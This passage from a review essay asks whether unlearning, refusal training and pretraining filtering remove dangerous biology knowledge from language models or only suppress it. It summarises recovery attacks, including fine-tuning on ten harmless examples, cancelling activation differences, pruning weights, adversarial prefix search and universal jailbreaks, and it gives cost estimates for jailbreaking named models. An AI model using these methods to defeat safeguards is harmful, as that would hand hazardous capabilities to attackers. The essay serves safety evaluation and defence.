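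Editing a single layer worked much better at first. Perl performance declined smoothly, the failed programs still looked like Perl, and all five runs reached the target while Python and Bash stayed within their damage limits. Edits to more layers managed this in at most two runs out of five. However, the target was modest, a loss of slightly more than half of the original pass rate, and the experimenters had picked the layer in hindsight. After fine-tuning on just eight examples, all five models recovered at least half of the performance they had lost. Comparing the training needed to recover Perl with the training needed to learn it, this looks like suppression, because eight programs can hardly teach a language. But the model still knew several other languages, and Proud and Fram did not measure how fast a model with no Perl at all would learn it.

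### Edits that rounding erases

Rounding can erase gentle edits. Developers usually train in fp32, a number format that stores each weight very precisely, and then publish and run the model in bf16, a coarser format that saves memory. Rounding to bf16 erases any change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values, and half the gap is roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. Near a weight of 0.0123, the possible values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is lost when the developer saves the model in bf16, while a change of 0.0001 survives.

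In early runs with gradient ascent and a simplified form of NPO, the saved copies showed between a seventh and a half of the effect measured during training. A larger follow-up on removal was inconclusive, but the evidence on attacks is clearer. When Proud and Fram retrained a Perl-edited model on eight examples with very small steps, 82% of the recovered skill disappeared in the 16-bit version, with a wide margin of error. With steps at least ten times larger, nearly all of the recovered skill survived in the settings they could measure.

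Rounding is no defence, since an attacker can take bigger steps. But a developer who tests in fp32 may rely on an edit that rounding will remove from the released model, or worry about an attack that rounding would undo when the weights are saved.

Fan and colleagues also compressed their twelve models by rounding each weight to 4 bits. The RMU models and those trained with the declining methods then scored lower on WMDP, but their MMLU scores fell considerably more, because compression had made them worse at everything. Gradient ascent and NPO models barely changed. Other researchers have found that 4-bit compression brings forgotten text back, but Fan and colleagues suggest that hazardous knowledge is less likely to return than memorised passages.

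### Finding the right weights first

Most of these failures happen because the weights that support the target also support things worth keeping. An obvious remedy is to find and edit only the weights or internal features behind the target. Proud and Fram tried four such localization methods. Two failed and two gave inconclusive results.

The first method splits a model's weights into components and deletes those linked to a fact. On a tiny model, weak edits left the facts intact, and strong ones damaged neighbouring facts or performance on general text. This happened even with the facts used to tune the method. Another version, tested on facts about film directors, lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to harm other film facts. Plain RMU had lowered accuracy much further, but nobody had checked its side effects as thoroughly.

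A third method, PISCES, edits internal features associated with a concept such as Harry Potter. The edited models resisted retraining better than RMU models did. But when Proud and Fram applied the same edit to randomly chosen features, several of the resulting models also resisted retraining. The resistance may have come from the type of edit rather than from the choice of features.

The last method resets a model's input embeddings for particular names. Recall of the associated facts fell to 6%. Copying in the corresponding embeddings from another model raised recall to about 80%, but those embeddings also contained facts, so the test couldn't establish how much the edited model had retained. The method also requires each name to have its own embedding, which was true of only 1 of the 307 names checked in Qwen3.

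Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training is not yet enough by itself to make the safety case for an open-weight model. Their evidence supports this for the methods and models they tested, but it may not hold for a frontier model with real weapons knowledge. Clean removal might be easier in a larger model if it stores subjects more separately, or harder if it holds more copies of the same knowledge.

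### The case for progress

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that localization could work if developers knew which weights to change. The researchers took details of fictional people, such as phone numbers, email addresses and driving licences, from a dataset called PANORAMA and divided the people into six groups. They then trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights so that each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods scored well when judged by the model's answers, but they edited the wrong weights, and the details resurfaced under attack. When the researchers limited a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the details well and the erasure withstood the same attacks.

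This result makes it hard to argue that removal after training is impossible in principle. But the experimenters had put the facts into known places late in training, and facts that a model learns in pretraining have no assigned place. Similarly, the only facts that Deeb and Roger's methods seemed to remove were ones they had added by fine-tuning.

Shankar and colleagues are more pessimistic about the methods developers can use today. Their survey distinguishes three outcomes. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answer under normal prompting. In representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never saw the material. They find that no family of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, and that most gradient methods achieve only suppression. In their account,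 gradient ascent takes the model along a new path rather than reversing its original training, and this leaves the underlying representations largely intact. They cite attacks by Łucki and colleagues that restored WMDP biology scores to their original level. Equivalence to a retrained model is a very strict standard, so a method that fails it may still have removed some knowledge, and a better method would first show up as attenuation.

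LOCUS, which Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, published in November, is probably the best candidate so far. It has three stages:

1. Pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. Swap the activations of one part of the network between the two and see how much the model's preference for the right answer changes. The parts with the largest effect are the ones to edit.
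2. Within those parts, find the directions in which activations differ between hazardous and harmless questions. Remove whatever in those directions doesn't overlap with the directions used for ordinary tasks.
3. Fine-tune against the remaining hazardous knowledge, changing only a small fraction of the weights (1% by default) and avoiding changes that would hurt general performance.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent reached a similar WMDP score but kept only 87.4%. A model edited with LOCUS for biology lost 27 points in biology and less than one in cybersecurity or chemistry. In activation-swapping tests, editing the parts LOCUS chose usually reduced accuracy more than editing the same number of random parts, which suggests that the chosen parts reflect real structure in the model. However, 38.9% is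 still well above guessing, and like all WMDP scores it comes from multiple-choice questions, which have the weaknesses that Fan and colleagues describe.

Das and Roy then fine-tuned the edited models on 100 biology questions. After 25 steps, the gradient ascent model's score had risen from 38.9% to 61.0%, close to the original 64.8%, while the LOCUS model's had risen only from 37.8% to 44.5%. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had reached 58.4%, regaining about three quarters of what it had lost, and was still improving. If the 100 questions didn't overlap with the test, the model could hardly have learned that much biology from them, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. Das and Roy claim only that LOCUS slows recovery, not that it deletes anything permanently.

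## How fine-tuning and jailbreaks bring suppressed capabilities back

Das and Roy tested their edited models by fine-tuning them on biology questions, so some of the recovery could have been new learning. That explanation is much less plausible when the training text is harmless, and barely plausible when a prompt restores the capability without changing any weights. Researchers have tried both methods on unlearned models and on models trained to refuse.

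### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used the published RMU model and trained the other two themselves, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO, which NPO adapts, is a standard form of safety training on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer to a dangerous question was a refusal.

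The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions, and all three altered versions scored below 30%. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set.

| Version | Score after alteration | Score after ten harmless examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

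General ability fell by less than two points on MMLU. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully.

The abstract calls the ten examples "unrelated", which is slightly overstated. They contain none of the forgotten material, but they come from the retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. An attacker could find similar text in any textbook.

### Why harmless data makes a better test

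Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the RMU model on five examples from the forget set, and it scored 62.4%. This score is slightly higher, with half as many examples, but it is weaker evidence of suppression because a model trained on the forgotten material may be learning it again rather than recovering old knowledge. A tester needs C_new to tell which, and C_new is rarely known.

Harmless data mostly avoids the problem, because it doesn't contain the answers to the WMDP questions. The RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 61.6% on 1,273 questions. That is about 400 more correct answers, and ten passages could not have supplied them. Deeb and Roger's test relies on the same reasoning.

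The text could still help by adapting the model to the subject or by supplying a background fact that makes some answers easier to infer. Łucki and colleagues did not measure this effect by running the same ten examples on a model without the knowledge. The effect seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of so large a gain.

### Attacks that teach the model nothing

Three of their other attacks add no knowledge to the model. In the first, they measured the average difference between the original and altered models' activations at each layer on dangerous questions, then cancelled that difference while the altered model was running. This raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, marginally above the original's. In the second, they deleted the 0.9% of the RMU model's weights that were most specific to the dangerous material, and its score rose to 54.0%. In the third, they searched automatically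 for a string of text that would restore the knowledge when placed before any question. The best string raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%.

The altered model must have contained the answers to hundreds of biology questions all along, because one average direction per layer can't hold them and deleting weights can't add any.

Li and colleagues had found that an automated search got only gibberish from an RMU model. For the third attack, Łucki and colleagues adapted that search to the way RMU works, and it succeeded, though on a smaller model. Surviving standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

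Recovered knowledge is not always usable. Some of the strings that scored best on multiple choice left the RMU model unable to hold a conversation. Others restored its ability to converse, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The experiments are strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that an attacker would get good advice from the model.

The NPO model recovered less than the other two under each of these attacks, reaching 45.1%, 40.4% and 46.0%. Łucki and colleagues take this as a sign that NPO may remove some knowledge, although NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. If they are right, premise 2 is too absolute, since some post-training may remove part of a capability and suppress the rest. They found no such advantage for RMU over ordinary refusal training. The same attacks worked against both, and they usually worked better against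 RMU.

### Forgetting everything except medicine

A developer could try to make a model forget far more than the dangerous material. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) specify only what a model should keep, such as medicine, and try to erase the rest. They have the model generate text on all kinds of subjects, then train it on that text to give every possible next word about the same probability. At the same time, they train it normally on medical instructions. The forget loss has the same form as in gradient ascent, but they average it over the model's own texts instead of a fixed forget set. Averaged this way, the loss does have a minimum, reached when the model's predictions are uniform.

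The suppressed capability appears to be gone. On OLMo-2-7B, an open-weight model, the share of jailbreak attempts that produced a harmful answer fell from 29.2% to 0.3%, while average accuracy on medical exams fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%. But accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.3% to 0.4%.

Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned one of their models on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that the harmful capabilities were "suppressed rather than fully erased" and recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune again.

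Their measure counts answers that another model judged harmful, whether or not they were correct, and all their models were small. The 40% therefore shows that the model was writing coherent harmful answers again, but not that it had regained any weapons expertise. The WMDP scores are better evidence of whether that expertise came back.

Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. As a baseline, Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary models on medical instructions with no unlearning. After this training, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 18.1% to 60.3%.

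### Why training would leave a capability in place

In refusal training, the loss depends only on how likely the model is to give certain answers. DPO shows this clearly. Let w be the refusal, l the harmful answer and x the request. As with NPO, π_ref is the original model's probability for an answer and π_θ is the current one. The loss is:

L_DPO(θ) = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β · m)

m = log[π_θ(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − log[π_θ(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]

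The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the refusal. If the refusal becomes 9 times as likely as before and the harmful answer becomes one-fiftieth as likely, then m = log 450. With β = 1, the factor 1 − σ(m) scales further weight updates, and it has dropped from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.002. Training on that example has practically finished, but the formula does not measure whether the weights still encode the harmful answer.

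A model could reach this low loss by losing its knowledge of the chemistry, or by keeping it and learning to refuse whenever the topic comes up. Learning to refuse is usually the smaller change, because the model can already recognise the topic and training only has to attach a different response to it. Erasing the chemistry would mean changing many weights that ordinary chemistry also uses, which the examples of good behaviour in the training mix discourage. Because training starts from the existing weights and moves in small steps, it tends to reach refusal first. This argument makes suppression the likely outcome but does not prove that it always happens.

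*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the switch is a single inhibitor, added by unlearning, that blocks all the unwanted material at once. If so, fine-tuning on any part of that material would disable the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

The first test of the idea used a very simple classifier that separates clusters of points from a background. Training it to treat two groups of clusters, A and B, as background reduced its accuracy on A to 2%. Reteaching it only B then raised its accuracy on A to 93%.

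Then they unlearned the same two groups in layers:

1. Unlearn A while training the classifier to keep B. If the hypothesis is right, this creates an inhibitor that blocks A and leaves B alone.
2. Unlearn A and B together. This adds another inhibitor, which may block both groups.
3. Reteach B. This disables the inhibitor from step 2, but the one from step 1 still blocks A.

This time, accuracy on A rose only to 30%. Qian and colleagues found more recovery where the groups overlapped more, so some of the recovery in both versions may be ordinary generalisation from B to nearby points in A. But both versions used the same points and reteaching, so the gap between 93% and 30% must come from how the unlearning changed the weights.

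The pattern partly carried over to Zephyr-7B. Qian and colleagues split the WMDP material into three parts and applied RMU either all at once or in layers. After they retaught the last part as multiple-choice questions, the ordinary RMU model scored 43% on the first part and the layered model scored 26%, about the level of guessing. When they retaught the first part instead, layering gave no protection: the layered model scored 50% on the last part, against 45% for the ordinary one. The hypothesis predicts this one-way protection for this case.

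Layering is still a weak defence. When Qian and colleagues retaught the last part with raw text instead of questions, the layered model's score on the first part rose to 36%. The method also takes more computing power and careful tuning at each stage, and they did not test it against fine-tuning on unrelated data. It is useful here mainly as evidence about why unlearning fails. The first of Łucki and colleagues' attacks supports the same explanation for RMU, since cancelling one direction per layer undid the whole edit. The attack supports that explanation less well for NPO, because the NPO model recovered only partly.

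Suppression doesn't always depend on a single change to the model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes earlier work in which Andrew Lee and others located components in a model's later layers that promote toxic output, then applied DPO. The components remained after training, but many small changes across the network together steered the model's activity around them.

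This result applies to weapons expertise only by analogy, because toxicity mostly reflects what a model tends to say and requires no special knowledge. Atil and colleagues also report a more relevant finding by Du and others, who compared base models with their post-trained versions. Facts stayed in largely the same places, while the internal directions associated with refusal changed a great deal.

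### What a jailbreak shows about refusal training

A jailbreak changes the prompt but not the weights. If a model refuses a question and then answers it correctly when someone rewords it, the answer must have come from the weights, unless the new wording contained it. Refusal training had only changed when the model gives the answer. Recovering the answer took no retraining, so the recovery effort in the ratio r is only the effort of finding the wording.

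A model's answers after fine-tuning or a jailbreak are evidence that a suppressed capability survived only if they are correct. A model that stops refusing but gives confident, wrong answers has not shown that it can do anything dangerous.

Jailbreaks can also get past unlearning. Sasaki and colleagues used a conventional unlearning method to train OLMo-2-7B against 40,000 harmful examples. The model then gave no harmful answers to two sets of plainly worded questions, but about 42% of attempts succeeded when jailbreak wording was added around the questions. In a smaller model, they found that jailbreak wording made the activations for harmful questions more like those for ordinary questions, which the unlearning had not affected. One would expect this if the unlearning depends on recognising a topic.

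For deployed models, the broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. It reports that the forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so they meet the requirement that the answers be correct. Many of the systems include monitoring as well as refusal training, but an attacker has to defeat every layer to get an answer, so each success still shows that refusal training left the capability in place.

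More recent tests found a wide gap between developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four leading models with the same automated toolkit and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
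|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every domain, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some of the models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The safeguards FAR.AI tested include filters on requests and outputs, and a filter can stop every attack without changing what the model can do. The good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't suggest that those models lack the dangerous capabilities.

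### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer badly, and if it always did, jailbreaks would be poor evidence that the capability had survived. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse the answers get. Because few people can judge the quality of bomb instructions, the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers. They told some models to refuse maths or biology questions and fine-tuned others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded ordinary maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking.

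They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

Tax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the unrestricted model's accuracy. JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse. A tax of 0 means the jailbroken model is as accurate on those questions as the unrestricted model, and a tax of 1 means it gets none of them right.

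The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking varied widely. One attack, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from the unrestricted model's 93.9% to about 8%, a relative drop of about 91%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got past refusals more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model gave a detailed solution to a problem about a drug smuggler's pay but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

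Among the other methods, overriding an instruction to refuse with a contrary instruction had no effect on accuracy, and fine-tuning and prompts full of sample answers largely preserved it. The mathematical ability was therefore intact, and the losses came from what particular attacks did to the question or to the model's reasoning. Proud and Fram's condition takes the maximum over attacks because one attack that recovers the capability is enough to show that it is there. Nikolić and colleagues' result still means that counting broken refusals without checking the answers overstates the help an attacker gets.

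The tax also doesn't measure how often an attack works. Prompts full of sample answers kept biology accuracy high but got past the refusal less than 20% of the time. An attacker who gets a refusal can see it and try again, but a novice who gets a fluent, wrong protocol can't easily tell that it's wrong. A high tax may therefore protect better against unskilled attackers than a high refusal rate.

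That protection has shrunk. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from skilled testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Accuracy fell by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning set to the maximum.

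Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, probably because they used different attacks. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and in their transcripts Opus 4.5 read codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. A better model loses less performance when it can read the disguise easily, but it cannot recover a question that the attack itself has garbled.

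Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. Across all the Claude models, they lowered performance by 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on WMDP biology, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer, agentic biology task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues call the link to reasoning suggestive because they used only five benchmarks. But the strongest attack, which an automated search had tuned against Anthropic's classifiers, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks reducing performance when arguing that a model is safe.

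Because the questions were harmless, these tests measure how much a jailbreak's wording interferes with an answer but provide little evidence of how often it defeats a refusal. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

### When a higher cost is enough

Someone can accept all this evidence and still defend suppression by arguing that safety doesn't require removal. Most people who might misuse a model hosted on the developer's own computers can't access its weights, don't know how to build a jailbreak and can't tell good laboratory advice from bad. Making the capability slow and expensive to recover may be enough to stop them.

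The AI Security Institute's figures support this reply. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay a dangerous ability becoming cheap and widely available. The delay is temporary because developers eventually reproduce any capability at lower cost, but governments and defenders can use it to prepare.

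However, refusal training may account for only a small part of this progress. The institute attributes it to several layers, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives the time needed for a jailbreak as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute notes that some monitors cover only one kind of misuse. Refusal training by itself probably adds a delay closer to minutes, with gates adding most of the remaining time.

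A universal jailbreak that takes an expert a day to find may take everyone else a few minutes to use, until the developer blocks it. The 10-minute attack was quick because the weakness was already public. FAR.AI says the building blocks of some jailbreaks that worked in its tests were on public forums and in code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

Hosting a model doesn't fully protect it against fine-tuning either, because some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models on their own data. A developer can screen that data for dangerous content, but screening would do little against an attack like the one by Łucki and colleagues, which used ten harmless examples. The developer would have to retest the model after each customer fine-tunes it, or gate the fine-tuned version too.

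Finally, an attacker who finds one model too expensive to break can try another. By FAR.AI's figures, the cost differed more than a hundredfold between models on the market at the same time. Raising the cost of breaking one model therefore prevents only misuse for which no more easily broken model would work as well.

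## Changing pretraining so that a capability does not form

Unlearning and refusal training start from a model that already has the dangerous capability, and attackers succeed by recovering what is still in the weights. If a developer changes pretraining so that the model never acquires the capability, attackers should have nothing to recover. This is the strongest case for removal and the main challenge to premise 3.

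A model trained on data with none of the dangerous material is the baseline in the ratio r, so a perfect filter gives r = 1. Real filters miss some dangerous text and discard some useful text. The effort needed to teach a filtered model the dangerous material it never saw matters as much as the ratio.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on the biology behind biological weapons. To filter out that text, a program first checked each document against a list of key terms, which a language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, then selected which of the rest to remove. Running the classifier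 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtering relied mostly on the word list and made little use of the classifier. The "strong" filter dropped every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage of training, which used more specialised text. The "weak" filter did the same to the pretraining documents and used the classifier only in the final stage, where it dropped 4.96% of documents. The results are therefore mostly evidence about a crude keyword filter that also discards a lot of harmless biology text.

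Filtering did not visibly affect scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues had to repair the WMDP biology test of dangerous knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They kept 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. A model that merely lacked the facts could still choose the longest answer on the original test, so a score near 25% after unlearning probably reflects interference as well as lost knowledge.

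The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and found that they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left their scores on dangerous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that redirects a model's activations on dangerous topics. This difference would be expected if the filtered models had no dangerous knowledge to recover.

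The attack still took little compute, about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost may deter a lone attacker, but the biology forget set came from research papers, which a patient person with some training could collect.

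The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two defences seemed to cover each other's weaknesses. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including the combinations. This attack is less useful than it might seem, because someone who can find the right document can also read it.

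O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

### Filtering words within documents

Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A news story on farming may contain two sentences about a pathogen, and a document filter must keep or drop the whole story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, and models of that size are too weak for tests of real weapons knowledge, so they tried to keep medicine out while preserving biology.

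To label every token, they first took an existing tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into interpretable features and picked out about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and used a looser criterion for neighbouring tokens so that the label covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that could label the whole training set with little compute. During pretraining, they either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder.

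The placeholder version worked better. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and got slightly worse at biology, with no detectable loss in other subjects. When the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused many ordinary questions too.

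The factor of 7,000 is a poor measure of how hard the model is to attack, because it compares training on general web text, where medicine is scarce. An attacker can fine-tune on medical text alone, starting with a model that is already good at English and biology. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test, the token-filtered model needed about nine times as much medical text to recover as the document-filtered one.

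Labelling errors are a serious weakness of filtering. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything suspicious, but this also removes useful text and lowers the model's performance in all areas.

### Putting the knowledge where a developer can delete it

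Another response to labelling errors is to let the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part of the network that the developer will delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes so that text on a chosen subject changes only chosen weights.

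Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They tested it by trying to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for biology. In this case it was 1 of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
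2. When an article is labelled as biology, run it through the whole network but let it change only the reserved weights.
3. When an article is confidently labelled as something else, switch off the reserved weights, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The method improves on filtering in step 4. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, they respond most strongly to biology text, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model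 would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have kept what it learned from all of it.

On Wikipedia, the masked model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well. It still knew more about those neighbouring subjects than the more heavily filtered model did. It needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The masked model and the more heavily filtered model each needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

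Deletion also gives the developer two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several subjects by adding a separate module for each. A single model with different modules switched on approximates five models trained on differently filtered data.

These methods have to be in place from the start of pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move knowledge after pretraining, in open-weight models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. The models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues copied the experts that dangerous text used most, trained the model so that such text changed only the copies, deleted the copies and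 then applied a light version of RMU. This lowered a Qwen3.5 model's WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4% and its MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Most of the MMLU loss was in biology and health subjects.

RMU may account for much of the effect. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. Putting the experts back into the cleaned model raised the score to 61.9%, so they did hold much of the knowledge.

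Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survived 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The Qwen3.5 model's biology score rose only to 42.8%, while that of a model treated with RMU alone rose to 78.3%. But they reattached the experts for the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The result therefore shows that a developer can keep training a model after moving the knowledge, but not what would happen if an attacker downloaded and fine-tuned the released model, which has no such experts to absorb new dangerous knowledge.

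### Pushing knowledge out during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) adds a second defence to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of what they had removed. This did little harm to general ability, although gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model. They suggest that the ordinary steps keep supporting useful predictions while the occasional ascent step works against medical ones. Gradient ascent also beat the six alternative objectives they tried, at least in small models.

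They measured how much medical text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

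The gain over filtering alone was about 20-fold, compared with threefold in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. If the filtered model counts as one that never learned medicine, r is about 20, and medicine is harder to teach to the altered model than to one that never learned it. Few results are stronger evidence against premise 3. However, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and the advantage shrank as they continued the attack. By the end, the altered model did no worse on medical questions than a token-filtered one.

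Two million tokens is also very little text in absolute terms, about 1.5 million words or fifteen to twenty books. It is 0.01% of the text in the model's pretraining.

The result also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which keeps a running record of recent changes. When the ordinary and ascent steps shared one record, the model looked far worse at medicine than when each had its own, but nearly all of the extra damage vanished within the first few fine-tuning steps. Suppression can therefore be shallow even when it is applied during pretraining, and a developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have preferred the weaker defence.

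### Why the fine-tuning figures do not compare

The figure of two million tokens seems to contradict the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood because the experiments measured different things, as the results for filtering alone show.

| Experiment | Model size | Filtered subject | Sign of recovery | Tokens needed after filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Quiz answers | Resisted about 300 million |
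| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Prediction of Wikipedia text | 85 to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Prediction of PubMed text | 0.10 million |

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much text an attacker needed before the filtered model predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can get much better at this by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, without learning many facts. Answering a quiz question about one mutation in one virus requires that particular fact, which might appear in a single paper or in none. Their unfiltered model was also easier to match because it had trained on about 20 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues' models. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the attacker's settings to match the unfiltered model with as little text as possible.

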